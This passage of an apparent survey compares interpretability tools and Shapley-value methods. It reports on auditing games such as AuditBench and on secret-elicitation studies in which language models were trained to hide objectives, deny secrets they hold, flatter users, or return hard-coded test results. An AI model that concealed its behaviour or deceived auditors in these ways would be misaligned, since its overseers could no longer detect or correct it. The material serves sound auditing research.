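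The proof starts with someone who gives "yes" a probability of p. Their best strategy is to guess the likelier answer, which is right with a probability of ½ + |p − ½|. A tool can raise accuracy only by changing p, and Pinsker's inequality limits how far a given amount of information can move p on average. For example, if p is 0.5 and the tool moves it to 0.55 or 0.45, accuracy rises from 50% to 55%, which takes less than a hundredth of a bit of information. But if p is 0.7 and the tool moves it to 0.8 or 0.6, the best guess is "yes" either way and accuracy stays at 70%, so a tool can provide information about a model without improving predictions.

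The limit is useful mainly when the information is close to zero. For a full bit, the formula allows accuracy to rise by 59 percentage points, but the most it could rise is 50, because one bit is enough to settle any yes-or-no question. The limit also applies only to perfect predictors. A real investigator may overlook something in the queries and answers, so a tool that presents the same information more clearly could help without adding any.

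### Planted decision trees

To control the confound, Zhong and colleagues trained 720 copies of Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google, to answer yes or no according to randomly chosen decision trees. For example, a model might decide whether to buy a car from a description with ten fields, such as brand, colour and price, of which its tree uses one to four. A third of the models learned to give the true reason after each answer, a third to give no reason, and a third to give a confident reason based on fields that the tree never uses.

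Every investigator received the same ten inputs with the model's answers. Some also received one tool's output for those inputs, or the model's own explanations. GPT-5.1 wrote a hypothesis about the rule, and GPT-4.1 applied it to 90 other inputs. The table shows how often these predictions matched the model's answers.

| Added to the ten answers | Models that give no reasons | Models that give true reasons | Models that give false reasons |
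|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's own explanations | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| RelP | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Gradients | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| Logit lens | 74.6% | 72.8% | 75.5% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |

Reading the model's explanations worked better than any tool when the explanations were true. When they were false, investigators who read them did slightly worse than those who saw only the answers, and mentioned the irrelevant fields more often than chance (21.8% against 15.2%). An auditor usually doesn't know which situation applies. RelP, which estimates each field's effect by passing relevance back through the network, helped in all three situations, by between 3.7 and 6.4 points. The logit lens, the sparse autoencoder and circuit tracing never added more than half a point.

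GPT-5.1 evidently missed information in the ten answers, which may explain part of RelP's advantage. Zhong and colleagues also tested a simple program that generates many decision trees consistent with those answers and combines their votes on each new input. The program doesn't use the models' internals, though it has the advantage of being built for rules that are trees. It scored 77.1% on the models that give no reasons and 78.5% on those that give false ones, where RelP scored 78.7%.

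RelP helped investigators identify which fields mattered more than it helped them work out the whole rule. It raised accuracy from 83.9% to 90.4% for rules with two fields, but only from 57.2% to 60.8% for rules with four. On the four-field rules, investigators' F1 score for naming the right fields, which penalizes both missed fields and wrong ones, rose from 34% to 57%. A tree with four fields has 15 splits, and knowing the fields does not reveal the threshold at each split.

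Using model internals also helped more when queries were scarce. With three answers instead of ten, RelP's advantage was about 10 points, except where the models gave true reasons. This advantage shrank as the number of answers increased, up to 50. An auditor who can run thousands of queries would probably gain less from RelP than one who can run ten.

### Presence and effect

Zhong and colleagues then examined why RelP and gradients helped when the other tools didn't. They measured how much of the variation in each tool's importance scores for five of the car fields, each with two possible values, depended on the field, its value, and whether the model's rule used it.

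| Tool | Which field it is | What value it has | Whether the rule uses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| RelP | 3% | 2% | 56% |
| Gradients | 5% | 2% | 19% |
| Logit lens | 47% | 0.2% | 2% |
| Sparse autoencoder, features ranked by activity and rarity | 33% | 2% | 0.2% |
| Sparse autoencoder, features ranked by gradient | 0.5% | 0% | 0.1% |

The logit lens tended to give a field such as "brand" a similar score in every model, whether or not the rule used the brand. Its scores reflected what the text was about, not what affected the answer. The unit in the bank's network that only copied the postcode was similar. A gradient measures how the output responds to a field, which is much closer to what the investigator needs to know.

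These figures depend partly on how Zhong and colleagues turned each tool's output into a score. For sparse autoencoders, they added up the activity of features whose written descriptions mentioned the field, so poor descriptions may partly explain the weak results. Circuit tracing's results are harder to explain, because the method is supposed to show how one feature affects another. Its output was so long that they had to filter and cut it to about 200,000 tokens before GPT-5.1 could read it, and useful evidence may have been lost or overlooked.

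They also had an AI research agent try to improve on these results. In about 25 hours, it tested 78 variants, including some that used attention weights and autoencoder features. The best variant combined RelP with candidate rules generated by a program. It raised accuracy from 80.7% to 82.7% on the car models and from 79.2% to 80.6% on models with other tasks. Both gains are small enough to be due to chance. The agent found no new source of useful information inside the models.

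Pando scores predictions, so it tests faithfulness to behaviour. RelP's results are good evidence that it identifies the fields that affect a model's answers, but they do not show how the network computes those answers. Zhong and colleagues do not claim that the models store their rules as trees.

### Auditing games

In auditing games, researchers train a behaviour into a model, and investigators who don't know what it is try to find it. These games test the more open-ended task of an auditor who is looking for hidden loyalties or deception and has no list of ten fields to choose from.

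Early auditing games used human investigators. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model to pursue an objective and conceal it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective. It also cites a 2025 game by Taylor and colleagues in which query-only access was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests. Such games are hard to repeat because suitable people are scarce and nobody can play again after learning the answer.

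Sheshadri and colleagues therefore used an AI agent, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, as the investigator. They planted 14 behaviours in copies of Llama 3.3 70B, a language model from Meta. The behaviours include always flattering the user, subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and giving only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. They planted each behaviour in two ways, by training on conversations that demonstrate it or on invented documents that describe it. They also trained every model not to admit its behaviour, using a weaker or a stronger method. This produced 56 models (14 × 2 × 2).

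The agent could always chat with the model, and in most runs it also had one extra tool. It then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour and succeeded if any of them was right. With chat alone, it succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The three best tools raised the success rate to between 51.6% and 58.0% without access to the model's internals. They used a second language model to write many varied inputs.

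Five tools used the model's internals: a sparse autoencoder, the logit lens, activation oracles and two kinds of steering. Steering adds a fixed direction to the model's activations as it generates text. The average effect of the five tools depended on how the researchers had trained the model.

| How the model learned the behaviour | Training against admitting it | Average effect of tools that use internals, compared with chat alone |
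|---|---|---|
| Documents | weaker | +6.7 points |
| Conversations | weaker | less than 1 point either way |
| Documents | stronger | −3.5 points |
| Conversations | stronger | −3.8 points |

The success of the best query-only tool also depended on how the model was trained. On models trained on documents, it found the behaviour in 86.6% of runs with the weaker training against admitting the behaviour and 82.6% with the stronger. Its overall rate was 58.0%, which implies a rate of only about 31% on models trained on conversations. The tool has the model continue pieces of text, so a model trained on documents about its own behaviour may reproduce parts of them. This makes the tool effective at recovering training documents, but a deployed model may have acquired an unwanted behaviour without being trained on a description of it. On the hardest models, which were trained on conversations and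 had the stronger training against admitting the behaviour, no tool of either kind improved on chat by more than 2.1 points.

The tools also differed in more than their access to the model's internals. The successful query-only tools could send 100 inputs at a time and use hints from the agent. Without the second model's help, the same techniques did no better than chat, at 34.5% to 35.0%. The sparse autoencoder, the logit lens and the activation oracles reported only on a fixed set of 50 prompts, and they might do better if the agent could choose the prompts. The results therefore show that these particular query-only tools were better, but not that queries are generally more useful than internals.

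Tools that use internals could make a large difference on individual models. One model was sceptical of AI regulation whenever a user mentioned specific legislation. With chat alone, the agent identified this in 1 of 16 runs. With the sparse autoencoder, the agent saw features related to regulation and criticism of governments, which led it to ask about AI policy, and it succeeded in 8 of 16 runs. It succeeded in 14 with activation oracles, but in 15 with each of two query-only tools. For the model that favours Anthropic's researchers, none of the tools that use internals helped, while the agent succeeded in 15 of 16 runs with one query-only tool.

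### Evidence that investigators don't use

Some tools in AuditBench produced good evidence about a behaviour without helping the agent find it. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap and give three reasons for it.

The agent often failed to use a tool properly. In two thirds of the runs where it could have had the model continue a text, it never did. The second model probably made such a difference because it did this work automatically.

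Tools could also distract the agent. One kind of steering, meant to make models more honest, often made them admit to faults they didn't have. The agent pursued these false leads, and its success rate fell from 35.5% to 22.3%. A query-only tool that supplied summaries of earlier test conversations had a similar effect. Agents that read the summaries questioned the model only about a third as often as agents without them, and their success rate was 30.9%.

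Finally, the agent sometimes saw relevant evidence but failed to guess the behaviour. One model, when given an impossible programming problem, wrote code that just returned the expected test results. The sparse autoencoder gave a strong clue by showing features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code instead of testing whether the model cheated. In another case, summaries of conversations described a model's steadily growing enthusiasm, which the agent mistook for a tendency to please the user.

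All three problems affected query-only tools as well as those that use model internals. A poor result in an auditing game may therefore reflect the investigator's limitations more than the tool's. Claude Haiku 4.5 was a relatively small model even in 2025, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect more capable agents to need less help.

### Secrets that models deny knowing

In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) gave the investigator a narrower task. They trained models to use a particular fact but deny knowing it. One type of model gave hints about a secret word, another followed an encoded instruction in its prompt, and a third answered questions as if the user were a woman, or in some copies a man. The investigator, a smaller language model, was told the type of secret and had to guess the secret itself.

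With ordinary questions, the investigator saw one of the model's replies and usually guessed the secret better when also given the output of a logit lens or a sparse autoencoder. To check that this extra information came from the secret, Cywiński and colleagues ran the same tools on the original model, before the extra training. Its activations did not help and sometimes misled the investigator, except with the encoded instruction, which the original model could already decode to some extent. The researchers did not test special prompting techniques on these questions, so the results show only that internals add to what a single reply reveals.

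They did test such techniques on questions that asked for the secret directly. For the encoded instruction and the user's gender, the best prompting techniques succeeded more than 90% of the time. The logit lens and sparse autoencoders also helped, but less. None of the methods worked well for the secret word, because training had strongly suppressed it, but some combinations of techniques did better.

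Cywiński and colleagues explain why access to internals helped less with direct questions. A model can refuse to reveal a secret without using it, so its activations at that moment may not represent the secret. But to give advice that depends on the user's gender, the model has to represent the gender somehow. An investigator who wants to read a fact from activations therefore needs a prompt that makes the model use that fact, even with full access to internals.

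The investigator did better with lists of words than with written descriptions of autoencoder features, perhaps because the secrets were short and specific while the descriptions were broad. Cywiński and colleagues also point out that a longer conversation might have revealed the secrets without any special technique, so it is hard to tell from these tests when an auditor would need the model's internals.

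### How training affects the results

A planted behaviour can be easier to find than a natural one because the training that planted it leaves traces. In an earlier version of their experiment, Cywiński and colleagues trained the secret-word models only on examples related to the secret. This biased the models' activations towards the secret word, and tools that use the models' internals were unrealistically successful. In the final version, they added at least ten times as many unrelated conversations, and those tools became largely ineffective when the investigator asked for the word directly.

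In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and Fornasiere (2026) studied 61 models of about a billion parameters each, made with seven training techniques. They found that the ease of identifying a behaviour from a model's internals depended strongly on the technique, the behaviour, the original model and how they had generated the training data. Large differences remained even between models that showed the behaviour equally strongly. The behaviour was often harder to find when they mixed it into a model's normal training, which is more realistic than adding it afterwards.

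Training can also damage a model in ways that make it harder to interpret. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) compared 80 of the Pando models that give no reasons with the original Gemma. The quality of their general conversation had fallen to 85.7% of the original's. Their written reasoning was easy to tell apart from the original's, scoring 46.7% on a scale where 100% means indistinguishable. When asked to explain a decision, one of these models might produce nothing. The researchers then trained new copies on the same rules with a method that learns from pairs of better and worse answers, which restored much of what the first training had damaged.

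Wang and colleagues ran nine tools on both sets of models. The logit lens improved most on the models that had recovered the most general knowledge and conversational ability. They also found that, among 19 of the models from Szablewski and colleagues' experiments, the logit lens worked better on those that had kept more general knowledge (a correlation of 0.76). These correlations don't show that the logit lens would outperform queries on undamaged models. But they weaken Zhong and colleagues' argument in Pando that tools that fail on small models with simple rules are unlikely to succeed in harder, real audits. That argument assumes the small models are easier to interpret, but they may be harder in at least one respect.

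Planted behaviours can therefore make tools look too good or too bad, depending on how researchers plant them. An auditor usually cannot tell which set-up best resembles the model she is examining. Wang and colleagues have since planted more realistic behaviours, such as a tendency to diagnose rheumatoid arthritis in women, and again found that investigators' success depended on how well the model had kept its original abilities.

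### Behaviours nobody planted

Karvonen and colleagues avoided these problems by testing tools on behaviours that models already had. They used the thousands of cases CHIVE had collected, such as the one in which parameter names led Gemma-3-27B to misread a function. For each case, another language model read the conversation and a proposed edit to the prompt, then estimated the probability that the edit would substantially change the behaviour. Some of these predictors could also make up to five calls to a tool that reads activations.

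The table shows results for 1,294 proposed edits to Gemma's prompts. The score is the probability that the predictor rates a randomly chosen edit that worked above a randomly chosen edit that didn't, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Added to the conversation | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.819 | 0.793 | 0.814 |
| Activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.784 | 0.810 |
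| Natural-language autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.654 | 0.808 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.809 | 0.746 | 0.812 |

No tool helped any predictor, and two tools clearly harmed Gemini's predictions. Karvonen and colleagues got the same result with a second model, Qwen3-8B. The result also didn't change when they allowed more tool calls, read more activations, or had an AI agent spend a night improving the prompts and settings. The predictors were much more capable than the agent in AuditBench, so a weak investigator is less likely to explain this failure.

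The tools influenced the predictions, but the good and bad effects roughly cancelled out. In one case where a tool helped, Gemma had recommended building a chatbot with MiniLM, a model that cannot generate text. The proposed edit added that the chatbot must reply in natural language. The descriptions of Gemma's activations contained nothing about MiniLM's limitation, so the predictor correctly reasoned that the edit would not help and lowered its estimate from 0.50 to 0.25.

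In another case, a user asked about streamers' goals on the website Twitch without naming a channel. Gemma looked up the channel "xqc", which it had copied from the default setting of an unrelated tool. Without descriptions of Gemma's activations, the predictor noticed that the name appeared nowhere else in the prompt, and it estimated a probability of 0.56 that changing the default would have an effect. The descriptions mentioned famous streamers. With them, the predictor wrongly concluded that Gemma had picked xqc as a celebrity and that changing the default would have no effect, and it lowered its estimate to 0.32.

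Karvonen and colleagues examined the natural-language autoencoder's descriptions for 479 edits that changed the behaviour. Only three cases had a description that explicitly identified the edited feature as the cause. Vaguer clues were common, but the predictor could usually find the same information in the conversation. The descriptions also made the predictor more likely to predict no effect. With Claude Opus 4.8, this lowered accuracy from 73% to 63% on edits that changed the behaviour and raised it from 74% to 81% on edits that didn't.

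This may explain why such tools do better in auditing games. A model trained to keep a word secret may have that word active in a conversation that never mentions it, and an investigator can find it by looking for whatever seems out of place. When Gemma misreads a function, the parameter names are already in the prompt, along with everything else Gemma has to process. The investigator needs to know whether those names affected the answer, and, as in Pando, tools that only read activations rarely show this.

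The test excluded activation patching and steering by design. A predictor that could change activations could approximate the experiment it was meant to predict, and one that could edit the prompt could run the experiment and see the answer. The exclusion was necessary for a fair test of prediction, but it left out the tools that give the most direct evidence about causes inside a model. The task has no practical value in itself, since anyone who can query the model can try the edit. Karvonen and colleagues intend it as a substitute for questions that nobody can check this way, such as whether a model behaved well because it had recognised a test without saying so. A tool that fails on this task deserves less trust on those questions, although they may differ from the task in ways that matter.

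Karvonen and colleagues tested whether these tools, even if they cannot identify the right explanation, might suggest explanations that nobody had considered. They used four published cases in which a natural-language autoencoder had suggested the cause of a behaviour. They described only the behaviour to two older Claude models and asked each for its five best guesses at the cause, ten times per case. In every case, each model named the published cause among its first three guesses in at least six of the ten attempts. Four cases is a small sample, and the researchers accept that the tools may still be useful for searching large numbers of conversations or for finding planted behaviours.

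A recent survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), overgeneralises when it cites the CHIVE results as evidence that current tools for studying a model's internals give AI investigators no clear gains. In AuditBench, activation oracles did better than chat alone on 8 of the 14 behaviours in the most favourable training set-up. Karvonen and colleagues also tested only tools that read activations, not gradients or RelP, so it is still unknown whether the advantage those methods had in Pando would extend to behaviours that nobody planted.

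## What each kind of method costs

When two methods answer a question equally well, the choice between them usually depends on how much computation each needs. For Shapley values, most of the computation goes into running the model. An exact calculation needs the expected output v(S) for every set S of known features, and d features have 2ᵈ such sets. Each v(S) takes one model call per row of background data, because each row supplies different values for the unknown features.

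Suppose the bank's next loan model has 20 features, and an analyst uses 100 background rows. The features form 1,048,576 possible sets, so an exact explanation of one decision takes about 105 million model calls. KernelSHAP with 2,000 sampled sets takes 200,000 calls. Its error falls with the square root of the number of sampled sets, so cutting the error to a tenth takes 100 times as many sets, which means 20 million calls. The exact calculation takes only about five times as many calls as that.

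Even 105 million calls can be practical if the model is small. *Verified SHAP* (Boetius, Bassan and colleagues, 2026) timed a program that tries every set of features, using neural networks trained on tabular data and 100 background rows. For credit records with 20 features, it took a median of 9 seconds on a graphics processor (GPU). Each extra feature doubles the work, so 30 features would take more than two and a half hours at the same speed, but the program ran out of memory on all the larger datasets.

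### Shortcuts for trees

Suppose the loan model consists of 500 trees of depth 6, each with 64 leaves. One model call takes 6 comparisons per tree, or 3,000 in total, so KernelSHAP's 200,000 calls take 600 million comparisons. Default TreeSHAP visits each leaf once instead of calling the model, and undoes the split for each feature on the path. In a tree of depth D, a path has up to D features and each split takes about D steps to undo, so T trees with L leaves each take about TLD² steps. For the loan model, this is 500 × 64 × 6², or about 1.15 million steps.

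| Method | Calculation | Work for one explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Every set, by queries | 2²⁰ × 100 × 3,000 | 315 billion comparisons |
| KernelSHAP, 2,000 sets | 2,000 × 100 × 3,000 | 600 million comparisons |
| Interventional TreeSHAP | 500 × 64 × 100 | up to 3.2 million leaf visits |
| Default TreeSHAP | 500 × 64 × 6² | 1.15 million steps |
| Linear TreeSHAP | 500 × 64 × 6 | 192,000 steps |

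These numbers are only a rough guide to running time, because a TreeSHAP step involves more arithmetic than a comparison. Default TreeSHAP computes a different quantity from KernelSHAP when features are correlated. Interventional TreeSHAP computes the same quantity as KernelSHAP, but its work grows with the number of background rows. With 10,000 rows instead of 100, it could need 320 million leaf visits.

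Measured times show the same large advantage for tree methods. In their 2018 TreeSHAP paper, Lundberg and colleagues explained a prediction from 1,000 trees of depth 10 with 100 features in 0.08 seconds. A year later, Lundberg and colleagues used kidney data covering 10,745 hospital visits and 333 features. They estimated that query-based methods would take almost two days on one processor to compute ordinary Shapley values for these data, and more than three years to compute values for every pair of features.

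If these estimates cover one explanation per visit, each explanation takes about 16 seconds for ordinary values and two and a half hours for pairs. A doctor could easily wait 16 seconds to understand one patient's prediction. The tree method matters more to a researcher who wants to explain a whole dataset or study interactions. TreeSHAP finds the values for pairs by running with each feature fixed as known and then as unknown. With 333 features, this also multiplies its running time several hundredfold, but from a much lower starting point.

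Linear TreeSHAP, which Yu, Xu and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Linear TreeShap*, reduces the cost from TLD² to TLD. It stores the totals that TreeSHAP keeps at each leaf as a polynomial. For the approval leaf in the small loan tree, the totals were 1/4, 1 and 1 for sets of zero, one and two features, and the polynomial is

¼(2 + y)(2 + y) = ¼y² + y + 1.

Each factor represents one feature on the path. The 2 means that knowing the feature doubles the share of cases that reach the leaf. Linear TreeSHAP adds up the polynomials of all the leaves below a split and processes the sum once, whereas TreeSHAP repeats much of the work at every leaf.

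Another variant, Fast TreeSHAP v2, saves time by using more memory. It prepares a table of results for each tree and reuses it for every applicant. Preparing the tables for the 500 trees takes about 12 million steps, after which each explanation takes about as many steps as it does with Linear TreeSHAP. These tables contain about two million numbers in total, but the table for a single tree of depth 16 with 65,536 leaves would contain more than four billion.

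### Products instead of sets

Fast algorithms can introduce numerical errors. Linear TreeSHAP stores each polynomial as its values at several points to make multiplication and division fast. Recovering the coefficients from those values requires solving a system of equations, which can greatly amplify small rounding errors. Mohammadi, Reznikov and colleagues (2026) criticise interpolation methods for this in *QuadraSHAP*. The risk increases with the degree of the polynomial, so it should matter more for very deep trees than for trees of depth 6.

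QuadraSHAP avoids the coefficients. It applies to models whose output is a product of one factor per feature, or a sum of such products. If feature j contributes the factor uⱼ when known and ũⱼ when unknown, the Shapley value of feature i is

φᵢ = (uᵢ − ũᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∏ [(1 − t)ũⱼ + tuⱼ] dt,

where the product covers all features except i. One can think of t as the probability that each of the other features is already known. Averaging over t from 0 to 1 gives every set its correct Shapley weight, without listing the sets.

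The original loan model f = ab is a product. With independent features that are each 1 half the time, the factors for high income and low debt are 1 when known and 1/2 when unknown, and the postcode's factor is always 1. Income's value is 1/2 times the average of (1 − t)/2 + t as t goes from 0 to 1. This expression is linear in t, so its average is its value at the midpoint, t = 1/2, which is 3/4. Income therefore gets 3/8, as before. In general, QuadraSHAP evaluates the product at several points and takes a weighted average. With d features, d/2 points (rounded up) give the exact answer, so 20 features need 10 points instead of about a million sets.

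QuadraSHAP often needs fewer points than an exact calculation requires, and it calculates in advance how many will keep the error below a chosen limit. Mohammadi and colleagues tested it on a model that predicts the survival of brain tumour patients from 396,065 features. The exact calculation used 198,033 points and took 311 seconds per patient on a GPU. With an error limit of one in a million, it used 41 to 53 points and took 0.36 seconds, not counting the time to set up the points.

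Tightening the error limit from a tenth to a millionth added only about four points. A sampling method whose error falls with the square root of the number of samples would need ten billion times as many samples to match this improvement. But the guarantee covers only the error from using fewer points, not rounding errors or the choice of background data. The experiment used only 30 patients as background data, and each one added to the computation.

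### When exact values are hard to compute

Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues (2025) studied which models have such shortcuts in *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values*. They identified which exact Shapley values can be computed in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. For the others, they proved hardness results such as NP-hardness. Nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-hard problem, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

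The amount of computation needed for Shapley values depends on the model, the version of Shapley values and the distribution of the data. The table gives the results for data distributions described by hidden Markov models, a family broad enough to include any finite dataset.

| Model | Baseline values | Interventional values | Conditional values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | polynomial | polynomial | hard |
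| One decision tree | polynomial | polynomial | hard |
| Trees whose outputs add up | polynomial | polynomial | hard |
| Trees that vote on a class | hard | hard | hard |
| Neural networks | hard | hard | hard |

Conditional Shapley values are hard to compute exactly even for a single tree, unless the features are independent, in which case they equal the interventional values. An algorithm that computed them quickly for every tree and dataset would also solve problems that experts believe have no fast solution. This helps explain why default TreeSHAP, which Lundberg and colleagues designed to estimate conditional values, doesn't compute them exactly.

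When a model adds the outputs of 500 trees, an algorithm can explain the trees one at a time and add the results, because the Shapley values of a sum are the sums of the Shapley values. This doesn't work if each tree votes and the bank approves the loan when more than half vote yes, because whether one tree's vote affects the decision depends on the other votes. An analyst can avoid the problem by explaining the share of trees in favour instead of the final decision, though this answers a slightly different question.

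The scale of the output can also affect how hard Shapley values are to compute. Logistic regression is a simple model, but Mohammadi and colleagues point out that exact Shapley values for its predicted probability are hard to compute in general, even when the features are independent. They are easy to compute for the logarithm of the odds, because each feature adds its own term. For the odds, each feature multiplies the result by its own factor, so QuadraSHAP can be used.

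These are worst-case results about exact values, so they do not rule out good estimates, or fast exact answers for particular networks. They apply even to someone who can read every parameter, so access to internals removes the difficulty only if the model also has a structure that an algorithm can exploit.

*SHAP Meets Tensor Networks* (Marzouk, Bassan and Katz, 2025) looks for such structure in a larger class of models. A tensor network represents a very large table of numbers as several small linked tables, and a tensor train links them in a chain. The paper proves that, with enough parallel processors, exact interventional Shapley values for tensor trains can be computed in time that grows only as a power of the logarithm of the problem's size. The result also covers decision trees, sums of trees and linear models, because they can all be rewritten as tensor trains.

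The condition about processors is demanding because one part of the calculation uses a number of processors proportional to the cube of the number of features. That cube is 8,000 for 20 features and a billion for 1,000. The result shows how far the work could be divided up, but it doesn't show how fast the calculation would run on a bank's computers.

The same paper examined binarized neural networks, whose weights and activations are all either −1 or 1. Limiting the number of units per layer makes exact Shapley values easy to compute, but limiting the number of layers does not, so a narrow network with many layers can be easier to explain exactly than a wide one with few. Ordinary networks are usually wide, and few people would make them narrow just to get exact Shapley values.

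### Bounds for neural networks

VeriSHAP, the algorithm in *Verified SHAP*, computes exact values for ordinary neural networks by handling many sets at once. It divides the sets into groups and calculates a lower and an upper bound on a feature's contribution in each group. It finds these bounds by passing ranges of numbers, instead of single inputs, through the network's layers, a technique developed to prove that networks meet safety requirements. It then averages the bounds using the Shapley weights. If the averaged bounds are too far apart, it splits some groups and repeats the calculation.

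For the loan neuron ReLU(a + b − 1), with a reference applicant of all zeros, income contributes between 0 and 1, depending on which other features are known. VeriSHAP can split the sets of known features by whether they include debt. Income contributes exactly 1 when debt is known and exactly 0 when it isn't. Each group has half the total weight, so income's Shapley value is 1/2. VeriSHAP never has to split on postcode, because its weight in the neuron is zero. With 30 more unused features, there would be over four billion sets without income, but two groups would still be enough.

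Boetius and colleagues report the following median times per explanation. "Within 10%" means the true value differs from the midpoint of the bounds by at most 10% of the network's output. "Failed" means the method ran out of memory or took more than 600 seconds. The last column gives the time for 100 repeated runs of KernelSHAP, which they reported for three of the datasets.

| Dataset | Every set | VeriSHAP, within 10% | VeriSHAP, exact | KernelSHAP, 100 runs |
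|---|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | 9 s | 16 s | 20 s | – |
| Mushroom | failed | 17 s | 25 s | 346 s |
| Default | failed | 127 s | 133 s | 123 s |
| Auto (25 features) | failed | 81 s | 316 s | 351 s |
| Breast cancer (30 features) | failed | 49 s | failed | – |
| Sonar (60 features) | failed | 13 s | failed | – |

One run of KernelSHAP took only about 1 to 4 seconds, while VeriSHAP's exact calculation took 7 to 100 times as long. Boetius and colleagues ran KernelSHAP 100 times to see how much its answers varied, but this may be unnecessary, because Covert and Lee's method estimates KernelSHAP's uncertainty from one run. VeriSHAP's advantage is its accuracy, which KernelSHAP could not match even with the largest samples that fitted in the GPU's memory.

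The running time depends on the network as much as on the number of features. For an image of a handwritten digit divided into 64 patches, VeriSHAP found exact values in 34 seconds. There are more than 10¹⁹ sets of patches, but the network's output was the same for very many of them. On three datasets with fewer than 60 features, VeriSHAP couldn't find useful bounds. All these networks are tiny compared with a language model, so for now VeriSHAP's main use is probably to check faster methods against exact answers.

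### Cheaper queries

An analyst with query-only access cannot use these shortcuts but can choose queries better. KernelSHAP usually samples sets in proportion to their Shapley weights, which favours very small and very large sets. With 20 features, it draws sets of one feature about five times as often as sets of ten. Leverage SHAP, a 2025 method by Musco and Witter, draws every set size equally often and corrects for this in the regression.

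Fumagalli and colleagues state the guarantee for this kind of sampling. For a fixed accuracy, the number of samples needs to grow only slightly faster than the number of features. But the guarantee is relative to the best possible surrogate of the same form, so it is weaker when the model has strong interactions and even the best sum of separate contributions fits badly. In practice the method works well. Leverage SHAP was more accurate than KernelSHAP when Boetius and colleagues compared both with VeriSHAP's exact values.

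PolySHAP, Fumagalli and colleagues' own method, gives more accurate estimates from the same number of queries by adding interactions to the surrogate. Paired sampling already captures interactions between two features, so PolySHAP improves on it only by including groups of three. Including all of them with 20 features brings the surrogate to 1,350 terms, which require at least as many samples. With 101 features, the most they tested, the surrogate would have more than 170,000 terms, far above their limit of 20,000 samples. They could include only a few groups of three when there were 60 or more features, and the gains were modest.

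The regression also takes on the order of mk² + k³ steps for m samples and k terms. For 2,000 samples and 1,350 terms, this is about 6 billion steps, ten times the 600 million comparisons that the tree model needs to answer the queries. PolySHAP would therefore be a poor choice for the bank's trees, where running more queries would take less computation. For a large neural network, each model call might take billions of operations, so the regression would add little to the total computation.

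Another way to reduce the number of model calls is to train a second network to predict the attributions, as FastSHAP and Guo and colleagues' DeepFaith do. Suppose that training such an explainer for the loan model takes 100 million model calls. It can then explain each new applicant in a single run of its own, whereas KernelSHAP makes 200,000 calls to the loan model per applicant. After 500 applicants, the trained explainer has the lower total, so it would soon save calls for a bank that decides thousands of applications a day, but not for an auditor who wants to examine 50 rejections.

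Trained explainers also make a different kind of error from KernelSHAP. If KernelSHAP's explanation for an applicant is too noisy, the analyst can run more queries. Rerunning a trained explainer gives the same explanation, even if it is wrong, so the analyst needs another method to check it. The explainer may do worst on unusual applicants, whose cases are often the ones people most want explained. The bank also has to retrain it whenever the loan model changes.

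### Gradients, occlusion and autoencoders

For neural networks, a convenient unit of computation is one forward pass, which computes the output for one input. A backward pass, which computes the gradients, takes roughly twice as long. The table compares methods on a text of 1,000 tokens, assuming that all forward passes take the same time.

| Method | Passes | Approximate cost in forward passes |
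|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 forward, 1 backward | 3 |
| Integrated gradients, 50 steps | 50 forward, 50 backward | 150 |
| Occlusion of 20 sentences | 21 forward | 21 |
| Occlusion of every token | 1,001 forward | 1,001 |
| KernelSHAP, 2,000 sets, one reference text | 2,000 forward | 2,000 |

One backward pass gives the gradients for all tokens at once, so a gradient method doesn't need more passes for longer texts. Occlusion needs one pass for each part it removes. It takes less computation than integrated gradients if a reader only wants to know which of 20 sentences mattered. Backward passes also use more memory, because the computer has to keep or recompute the activations from the forward pass.

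Gradients save even more compute when used to study the network's components. A model with 32 layers of 32 attention heads has 1,024 heads, and patching each one separately takes 1,024 forward passes for every pair of inputs. Attribution patching estimates all the effects from two forward passes and one backward pass, which together take about as much compute as four forward passes. RelP is more accurate and takes about the same amount of compute.

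Sparse autoencoders take little computation to use but a lot to train. Collecting activations from a billion tokens, for example, means running the model on a million texts of 1,000 tokens each. Integrated gradients could explain more than 6,000 such texts with the same amount of computation. The researcher also has to train the autoencoder, often for several layers, and use another language model to name its features. After that, reading the features of a new text takes one forward pass and a small extra calculation.

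Sharing can spread this cost over many users. Once an autoencoder for an open-weight model is published, other investigators can use it at almost no cost, while a company with a private model has to pay for its own. Much the same is true of activation oracles and natural-language autoencoders, which both require training copies of a language model before anyone can use them.

### Paying per token

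Karvonen and colleagues report that a complete CHIVE investigation costs about $1 to $2 in token charges when Anthropic's Claude Opus, which cost $5 per million tokens read and $25 per million written, acts as the investigator. Cheaper models also investigated successfully, for less than a tenth of that cost. The measured effects of the edits are equally valid with a weaker investigator, because they come from new responses and not from its judgement, but a stronger one may find more interesting behaviours and test better ideas.

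Testing a few hypotheses can be much cheaper than testing every word. Suppose the model under study is also priced like Opus, and each response takes 200 input tokens and 100 output tokens. One response then costs about a third of a cent. An investigation that collects 30 responses to the original prompt and to each of ten edited versions needs 330 responses, or a little over $1, plus the investigator's own charges. Rauba and colleagues' method replaces every token in turn, so it doesn't depend on anyone guessing the cause. With three replacements for each of 200 tokens and 40 responses per replacement, it needs 24,000 responses, or about $84.

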